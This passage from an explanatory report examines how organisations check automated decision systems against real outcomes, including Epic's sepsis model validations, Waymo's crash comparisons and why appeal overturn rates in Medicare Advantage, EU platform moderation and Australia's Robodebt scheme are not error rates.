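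A sample of this size is also unreliable for detecting an increase in misses. If the agency acted whenever it found eight or more, it would have a false alarm about 7% of the time and fail to notice a doubling of the misses almost 40% of the time. Investigating 10,000 claims would be much more informative, with about 43 misses found, give or take 7. But it would mean investigating nearly 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. The agency could investigate fewer people by checking more of the claims that only just escaped a flag and then weighting the results, as with tests on unusual cases. It would still need to check some claims with very low scores, because an unexpected error could be anywhere.

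### Learning from lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes an organisation already has part of the missing information because its staff approve cases at different rates. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers.

| | Approved | Defaults among those approved | Possible default rate among all 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 700 | 56 | 5.6% to 35.6% |
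| Lenient officer | 900 | 90 | 9% to 19% |

Each range runs from a low end where every refused applicant would have repaid to a high end where none would have. Because the lender assigned applicants at random, the narrower range applies to both groups.

The lender can also compare a model with the strict officer. It takes the 900 people whom the lenient officer approved and removes the 200 with the highest risk according to the model. If 42 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model's default rate is 6%, compared with the strict officer's 8% at the same approval rate. This comparison requires no new loans and works even if the officers relied on impressions that nobody recorded.

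However, it works only if the applicants are comparable, which they are not if the lenient officer handles the easier cases. The outcomes for the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused also remain unknown. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some people are so easy for humans to refuse that they never appear in the data. When the decision-makers knew things the records leave out, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can establish only a range of possible values for some measures of error, unless it adds further assumptions.

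### Why an alarm on the input data is not enough

Because outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, many organisations also monitor the data going into the model. A drift alarm compares, for example, the ages, jobs and wages in this month's claims with those in the training data, and goes off if they differ by more than a set amount. It can react within days because it doesn't depend on outcomes. When a large factory closes and thousands of unfamiliar claims arrive, the alarm gives the agency a reason to investigate some of them immediately.

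But a change in the inputs doesn't always cause errors. If more young people claim and the screener handles their claims well, the alarm is false. Errors can also increase while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new law lets people keep their benefits while they earn up to $200 a week. Claimants may keep reporting the same jobs and wages, but many claims that used to be improper are now proper, and the screener will still flag them.

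An alarm on the input data would also fail to detect the harm that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, even as a hundred more patients died. Their proof assumes that the mix of patients is the same before and after the hospital starts to use the model.

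## What have outcome comparisons shown about systems in use?

Researchers have checked two widely used AI systems against real outcomes in some detail. One warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, and the other drives Waymo's taxis. They found serious weaknesses in the sepsis system, while the results for Waymo's system have been largely favorable.

### A sepsis warning that missed two thirds of cases

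Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, nobody had published an independent test before 2021.

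Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. Their published counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
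| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, so an alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had it. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

For 660 of the 843 correct alerts, the patient received antibiotics on time anyway, so most of the correct alerts could have added little. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

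The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's figure differed from the Michigan researchers' because the two sides defined the outcome differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The Michigan figure is more useful because a hospital wants a warning before its doctors notice the problem.

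### When a warning repeats what doctors already suspect

In 2024 the computer scientist Jenna Wiens and her colleagues at Michigan showed that the model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when the predictions are made. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is hardly better than chance.

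Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. Wiens and her colleagues think some of the model's inputs reflected such suspicions. Antibiotics were one input, for instance, and a patient is more likely to be taking them if a doctor already suspects an infection.

This makes the model a poor second layer. If a doctor misses a patient's sepsis, nobody orders the tests and drugs that would raise the score, so the model is likely to miss it too. An evaluation that counts every prediction can't reveal this, because its correct predictions include those made after doctors had already decided that a patient had sepsis.

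### How long the replacement took

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, so their publication can't have prompted the project. But the new version addressed some of the same weaknesses. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, instead of the company's earlier definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

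Many hospitals were slow to switch to the second version. In May 2025, almost four years after the Michigan study, 125 health-care organisations were still using the first version and 78 were using the second, according to Epic figures given in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The University of Michigan seems to have relied on the first version for its alerts until November 2024.

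The work involved may explain part of the delay. Before Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals, could test the new version, Dutta and colleagues had to match each of its inputs to the hospitals' records and retrain it on about 250,000 patient visits.

### Is the second version better?

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with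 13% to 26% for the new one.

The new version was better at every site, but how well it worked varied a good deal.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

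The third row shows why each hospital needs its own test. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer, and only a comparison with its own outcomes would have revealed this.

The last row concerns patients the researchers excluded because they developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The model's scores are unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases there.

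The alerts may also have affected the outcomes used to judge them. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might lead a doctor to order them, which could make the alert count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis was no more common after the switch than before, which suggests that this effect was small. But the old version was already sending alerts before the switch, so the comparison can't show how much alerts from either version affected the records. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether the new version saves lives.

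### Why one model can have several accuracy figures

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston and calculated its accuracy in two ways. Counting each hospital stay once gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. Counting each prediction separately gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

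The first method is the usual one, but it favours the model. For a patient who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, while those with sepsis stayed for about a week, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert. The second method checks each hour whether a patient with a high recent score developed sepsis within the next eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

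The AUC of 0.62 is probably lower than many hospitals would get. Wong and colleagues also counted predictions separately and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but their hospitals had retrained the model on local patients, and the Boston hospitals had not. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Both high scores and sepsis are most common soon after patients arrive, so pooling all the hours may raise the AUC merely because the model gives new arrivals higher scores.

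Hospitals often reduce alerts by muting them for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, although they note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can mute a later correct one. A measure meant to keep staff from ignoring alerts may therefore cause new missed cases, so a hospital should test the model with muting on.

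The choice of outcome also matters. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 patient visits and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

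The scores were the same under every definition, but one definition counted more than twice as many cases as another. A vendor or hospital that chose the definition after seeing the results could report an AUC of 0.94.

Easy cases can also raise the overall AUC. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among the patients who were admitted, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. Much of the overall 0.89 therefore seems to come from distinguishing very ill people from those well enough to go home, which doctors can usually do without a model.

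### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Crashes are easier to count than sepsis cases. US regulators require companies that run driverless cars to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag inflates, and police reports record crashes between human drivers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, studied the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

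Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The update uses the methods of Waymo's peer-reviewed papers, but the newer figures are the company's own. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
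| Any injury, at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The first row contains only three Waymo crashes, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs up to about nine, and even nine crashes would be a reduction of about 85%. The row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show the effect on deaths alone.

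Rear-end collisions showed the least improvement and now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how many of these the Waymo car could have avoided.

### Is the benchmark fair?

One dispute concerns unreported crashes. A national estimate suggests that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises human drivers' injury crash rate to account for them. The true share may differ between cities, but even without the adjustment, the improvement in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

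The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. It can show that Waymo's cars crash less often than the existing mix of drivers, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says it can't calculate a reliable crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

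Insurance claims provide a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains very little of the difference. Unreported crashes affect insurance claims and police reports differently, but Waymo took part in both comparisons.

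The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, even though crashes are generally more frequent late at night. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not hold on other roads.

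Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles could make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is. In the United States in 2022, police reported about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so crashed vehicles per million miles is the right kind of benchmark.

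Comparing the kinds of crashes instead of their rates avoids some of these problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars from all the companies that report to the regulator. The comparison doesn't depend on mileage figures, but it can't show whether the cars crash less often. If one type of crash falls proportionally more than the rest, its share of all crashes must shrink. In Waymo's data, intersection crashes make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. The results in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* agree in direction with Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

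There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these roads. This evidence does not rule out particular faults, since cars in the same fleet illegally passed school buses.

### How often do organisations check?

Such thorough comparisons seem to be uncommon. Wong and colleagues, citing research on American hospitals, report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. When Tuttle and colleagues published their results in June 2026, they knew of only three earlier external tests of the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, although 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Other hospitals may have tested it without publishing their results, but those results don't help anyone else.

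Rao and colleagues looked more broadly at how AI is monitored after release. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for this monitoring are still "nascent". Their report draws on expert views and published work, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of organisations monitor their systems. It mainly covers generative AI, for which the right outcome is often less clear than whether a patient developed sepsis or a car crashed.

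Rao and colleagues group the general barriers into five categories, and the sepsis model illustrates most of them. The first is a lack of trusted methods and tools. Even though the sepsis model produces a single number, researchers using accepted methods calculated AUCs of 0.62 and 0.86 for it on the same patients.

The second is limited visibility. Developers and users often don't share information about data, model components or incidents. Epic gives only its customers full details of how it developed the second version of its model, which makes it harder for others to find out why the model fails.

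Rapid model changes are another barrier. The first test of Epic's second version across several health systems appeared in February 2026, more than three years after that version's release. A company that replaces its model every few months could withdraw a version long before anyone published a comparable test of it.

Monitoring also takes money and skilled staff, and Rao and colleagues found that organisations struggle to hire people who can do it. Reviewing records by hand to confirm outcomes is especially slow. Dutta and colleagues studied nearly 200,000 visits but checked their automatic sepsis definitions against the records of only 35 patients.

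The remaining heading covers incentives and organisational culture. A vendor may lose sales if it publishes a poor result, while a hospital that finds one has to retrain the model, replace it or explain why it is still in use. Rao and colleagues also leave open who should do the monitoring. Only Epic could change the sepsis model's software, but it didn't have all the outcome data that the hospitals held.

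## Do appeals by affected people correct errors?

An appeal obliges someone to review a decision when the person affected asks, so it makes use of what that person knows about the error. A claimant whose benefits stop by mistake usually knows it the day the letter arrives, whereas Epic's first sepsis model had been in use for about three years before outside researchers showed how often it was wrong.

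### Two jobs, and what each needs

An appeal can correct one decision and also reveal a fault that affects many people. Suppose a tribunal restores the benefits of a fisherman whose employer reported a yearly bonus as a monthly wage. If the agency then searches its files for the same mistake, it can restore payments to people who never appealed.

An appeal can correct a decision only if the agency tells the claimant about the decision and explains the reason for it, because nobody can dispute a wage figure they haven't seen. The claimant also needs enough time to find old payslips. The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and the freedom to question the rule behind it, since a reviewer who applies the same faulty manual will reach the same result. Even a fair tribunal won't correct the underlying fault unless someone records why appeals succeed and tells people who can change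 the system.

The screener wrongly flagged 4,900 claims. If 10% of those claimants appeal and 80% of them win, the 490 appeals correct 392 errors, or 8% of the 4,900. Doubling the share of claimants who appeal would correct another 392 errors, while perfect hearings would correct only another 98.

Tracing the causes could achieve more than either. Suppose 120 of the 392 successful appeals involved a misreported bonus. If people with this problem appealed and won as often as everyone else, about 1,500 of the wrong flags had the same cause, and the agency could help about 1,380 people who hadn't appealed. It would still learn nothing about the 400 improper claims that the screener missed, because people rarely appeal a decision to pay them.

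### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. It is often the only published figure about a system's mistakes, so people tend to treat it as the system's error rate. The table shows two hypothetical systems that each refuse 1,000 claims.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 50 | 50 |
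| Appeals against correct refusals | 18 | 50 |
| Appeals won | 40 | 40 |
| Overturn rate | 59% | 40% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 10% | 50% |

The overturn rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the system is wrong. System B is wrong five times as often as system A but has a lower overturn rate. With system A, half of the wrongly refused people appeal and hardly anyone else does. With system B, one in ten refused people appeals, whether or not the refusal was correct.

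### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers cover about 33 million Americans through Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the government's own Medicare scheme. Some treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve them in advance. KFF, a health research organisation, has compiled the data insurers report on requests for this approval. The figures cover all refusals, and insurers don't have to identify which ones involved AI.

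According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers decide the first appeal themselves, and they fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 denials, or about 9% of them all.

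If every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was correct, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. Even the 9% is uncertain, because a doctor may have supplied a document with the appeal that was missing from the original request.

The latest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), show that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard prior authorization requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. Comparing these figures with the earlier ones doesn't establish that either rate changed, because the new figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests. The overturn rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

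The share of appealed refusals that insurers reverse differs between treatments. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives an overturn rate of only 36% for long-term care hospitals.

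The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and was concerned about the refusals nobody had appealed. According to Connole, the insurers' association AHIP objected that the inspector general had ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of such care. Those differences may be a reason to examine requests closely, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly every refusal they reconsidered.

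### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, which handled half of the nursing requests in the inspector general's study. The Medicare Rights Center cites reporting that the company uses AI to assess what care people need. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals that were appealed. But assuming people appealed all refusals equally often, the overturn rate for other refusals was about 92%, so the problem would be nearly as large without naviHealth.

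Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, a naviHealth tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

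The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than one refusal in 500, and the 90% figure is almost no evidence of how many of the other refusals were wrong. Social media posts about the case have cited it as the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes the decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make them, and that staff use the tool to plan patients' care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

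UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not completed the appeals process. The plaintiffs answered that nobody can complete it because UnitedHealth approves any appeal that reaches a late stage, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If that is true, successful appeals helped individual patients while preventing the court from reviewing the tool. In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but let two claims based on the patients' insurance contracts proceed.

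The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, and the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth has also tried to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that it is too late to add this defence.

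### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act produces far more appeals than Medicare Advantage does. Platforms must tell users when they restrict a post or an account, and users can complain to the platform. Users can also go to an independent out-of-court body at little or no cost. People who reported a post can appeal if the platform leaves it up, so appeals can expose missed violations as well as wrongful restrictions. As in Medicare Advantage, the figures cover decisions by both people and automated systems.

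Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over about two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39% of the original decisions, according to Maynard's tally of their own reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Reversal rates ranged from 10% at YouTube to 94% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

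Only 14,989 disputes went to out-of-court bodies in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions.

A third explanation probably accounts for much of the figure. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed post, the out-of-court body often can't examine it and decides for the user by default. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that over 7,000 of the more than 10,000 decisions by Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, went to users by default. In the nearly 3,000 cases that the centre could examine, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Overall, users won nearly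 nine times in ten.

Users might have lost many of the cases they won by default. The centre received more than 4,600 admissible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100. Users won about a third of the suspension cases the centre could examine. Meta may have supplied content mainly where it expected to win, so that share isn't a reliable estimate for the rest of the cases. The default rule still makes sense, because without it a platform could win by withholding the evidence.

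Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could examine. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

Winning an appeal may not change anything, because the out-of-court bodies' decisions are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports the outcomes of complaints to User Rights, a body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. Complainants got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. These figures include cases that complainants lost and cases in which the platform conceded before a ruling.

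Eder and colleagues also argue that platforms could use the rulings to improve their moderation, for example by adjusting the thresholds of automated systems or retraining staff. This would serve the second purpose of an appeal, but only if platforms choose to do it.

### How Robodebt survived its defeats

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme kept using an unlawful method for more than two years after a tribunal began to reject it. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a simple rule, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits.

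Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures from employers. When these didn't seem to match what a recipient had declared, the system sent the recipient a request for an explanation. If the recipient didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and calculated a debt. As with Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages, people who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have hidden income while on benefits.

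The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, officials had investigated such mismatches themselves, if necessary by asking the employer. Now recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old, and some never received the letter because they had moved.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From March 2017 several of its members, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at this level. The department did not appeal to a higher level, where a decision would have been public. It complied with each ruling but continued to send averaged debts to other recipients.

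Averaging ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averages alone. The commission also criticised officials for failing to act on the tribunal's rulings. It recommended publishing rulings with wider implications, so that a department could not keep losing cases without the public knowing.

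### Who appeals, and what might persuade more people to?

People don't necessarily appeal most often where they are most likely to win. KFF reports 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run scheme, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services.

| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated non-emergency ambulance trips | 19.6% | 26.3% |
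| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

An ambulance company that makes the same trip every week may have more reason to appeal than a patient who needs one wheelchair. The few people who appealed over equipment may have had unusually strong cases, or many other wrong refusals may have gone unchallenged.

Automatic review might help people who give up too early. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other US insurance programmes, Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, don't have this step. In 2025 their insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that knowing an outsider may check their answer leads insurers to review appeals more carefully.

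This is weak evidence, because the programmes cover different people and services, and insurers in the other two aren't required to publish how many appeals they receive. Automatic review also starts only after a first appeal, so it doesn't help the almost nine in ten people who never appeal.

The benefits agency could test whether simpler letters help by sending half of the flagged claimants its usual letter and the other half a page that gives the exact wage figure behind the flag, with a form for correcting it. With 2,450 wrongly flagged people in each half, an increase in their appeal rate from 10% to 15% would mean about 120 more appeals, too large a difference to be chance. The agency should count corrected errors as well as appeals, because a clearer letter might also lead more correctly flagged people to appeal.

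### The legal right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

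Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people affected by a serious decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The article covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems, including some that help to decide benefit claims, even if a person made the final decision. It doesn't entitle the people affected to a new decision.

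The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than the GDPR does, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions made this way, and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result.

The British rights and those in Article 22 apply only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. HMRC said that its staff had decided to suspend child benefit payments, and if their involvement was meaningful, these rights would not have applied. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. However, none of these rights obliges an organisation that loses one appeal to look for other people with the same problem.

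### Expensive appeals and strategic ones

Appeals take skilled staff time. If each takes a reviewer one day, the 490 appeals from wrongly flagged claimants would take one person more than two years, and appeals from correctly flagged claimants would add to this. An organisation can reduce this work by reconsidering its decision before a full review. At User Rights, platforms settled 35.8% of completed cases this way, although the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Removing the cause of successful appeals saves more time, because later claimants then have nothing to appeal against.

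Some people also appeal without a good case, perhaps to delay a decision or to wear the reviewer down. Maynard's figures include 1.65 million suspensions in half a year for clearly unfounded complaints. Some of these users were probably abusing the system. But YouTube imposed more than 90% of the suspensions, and it was among the platforms that least often reversed their own decisions. It is unclear from the figures whether YouTube's users complained with less reason or YouTube judged them more harshly.

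Organisations can be strategic too. An insurer that reverses four out of five appealed refusals avoids paying for nearly all of the refused care if only one patient in nine appeals. It has little reason to correct its first decisions unless someone makes it examine the refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators address whatever in the first reviews was causing the high overturn rate for nursing care. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

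## When does challenge from outside change a system?

The tribunal that rejected Robodebt's averages understood the fault and was independent of the department, but it could not make the department change its system. US banking agencies use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that gets a faulty model changed.

### What makes a challenge effective

The agencies' April 2026 guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about changes, at any stage from development to monitoring. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. If they lack one of these, the others can be useless. For example, a statistician at the benefits agency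 might prove that the screener mistreats seasonal workers. But she may soften her report if the manager who bought the screener decides her promotion, and the screener will stay as it is if nobody senior reads the report.

The 2011 guidance on model risk management for banks asked for "incentives, competence, and influence". According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the earlier guidance also dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Under the new version, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its departments. This is partly right, since a separate department can do careless work, but it is much easier to check whom a reviewer reports to than whether the reviewer held something back.

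Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of their models, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can go wrong at the same time. Suppose the benefits agency's screener, fraud model and budget forecast all use the same wage records. Three validators could each approve one model without anyone noticing that a single error in the records would affect all three. To spot this, someone needs a list of the agency's models and what goes into each, like the inventory many banks keep.

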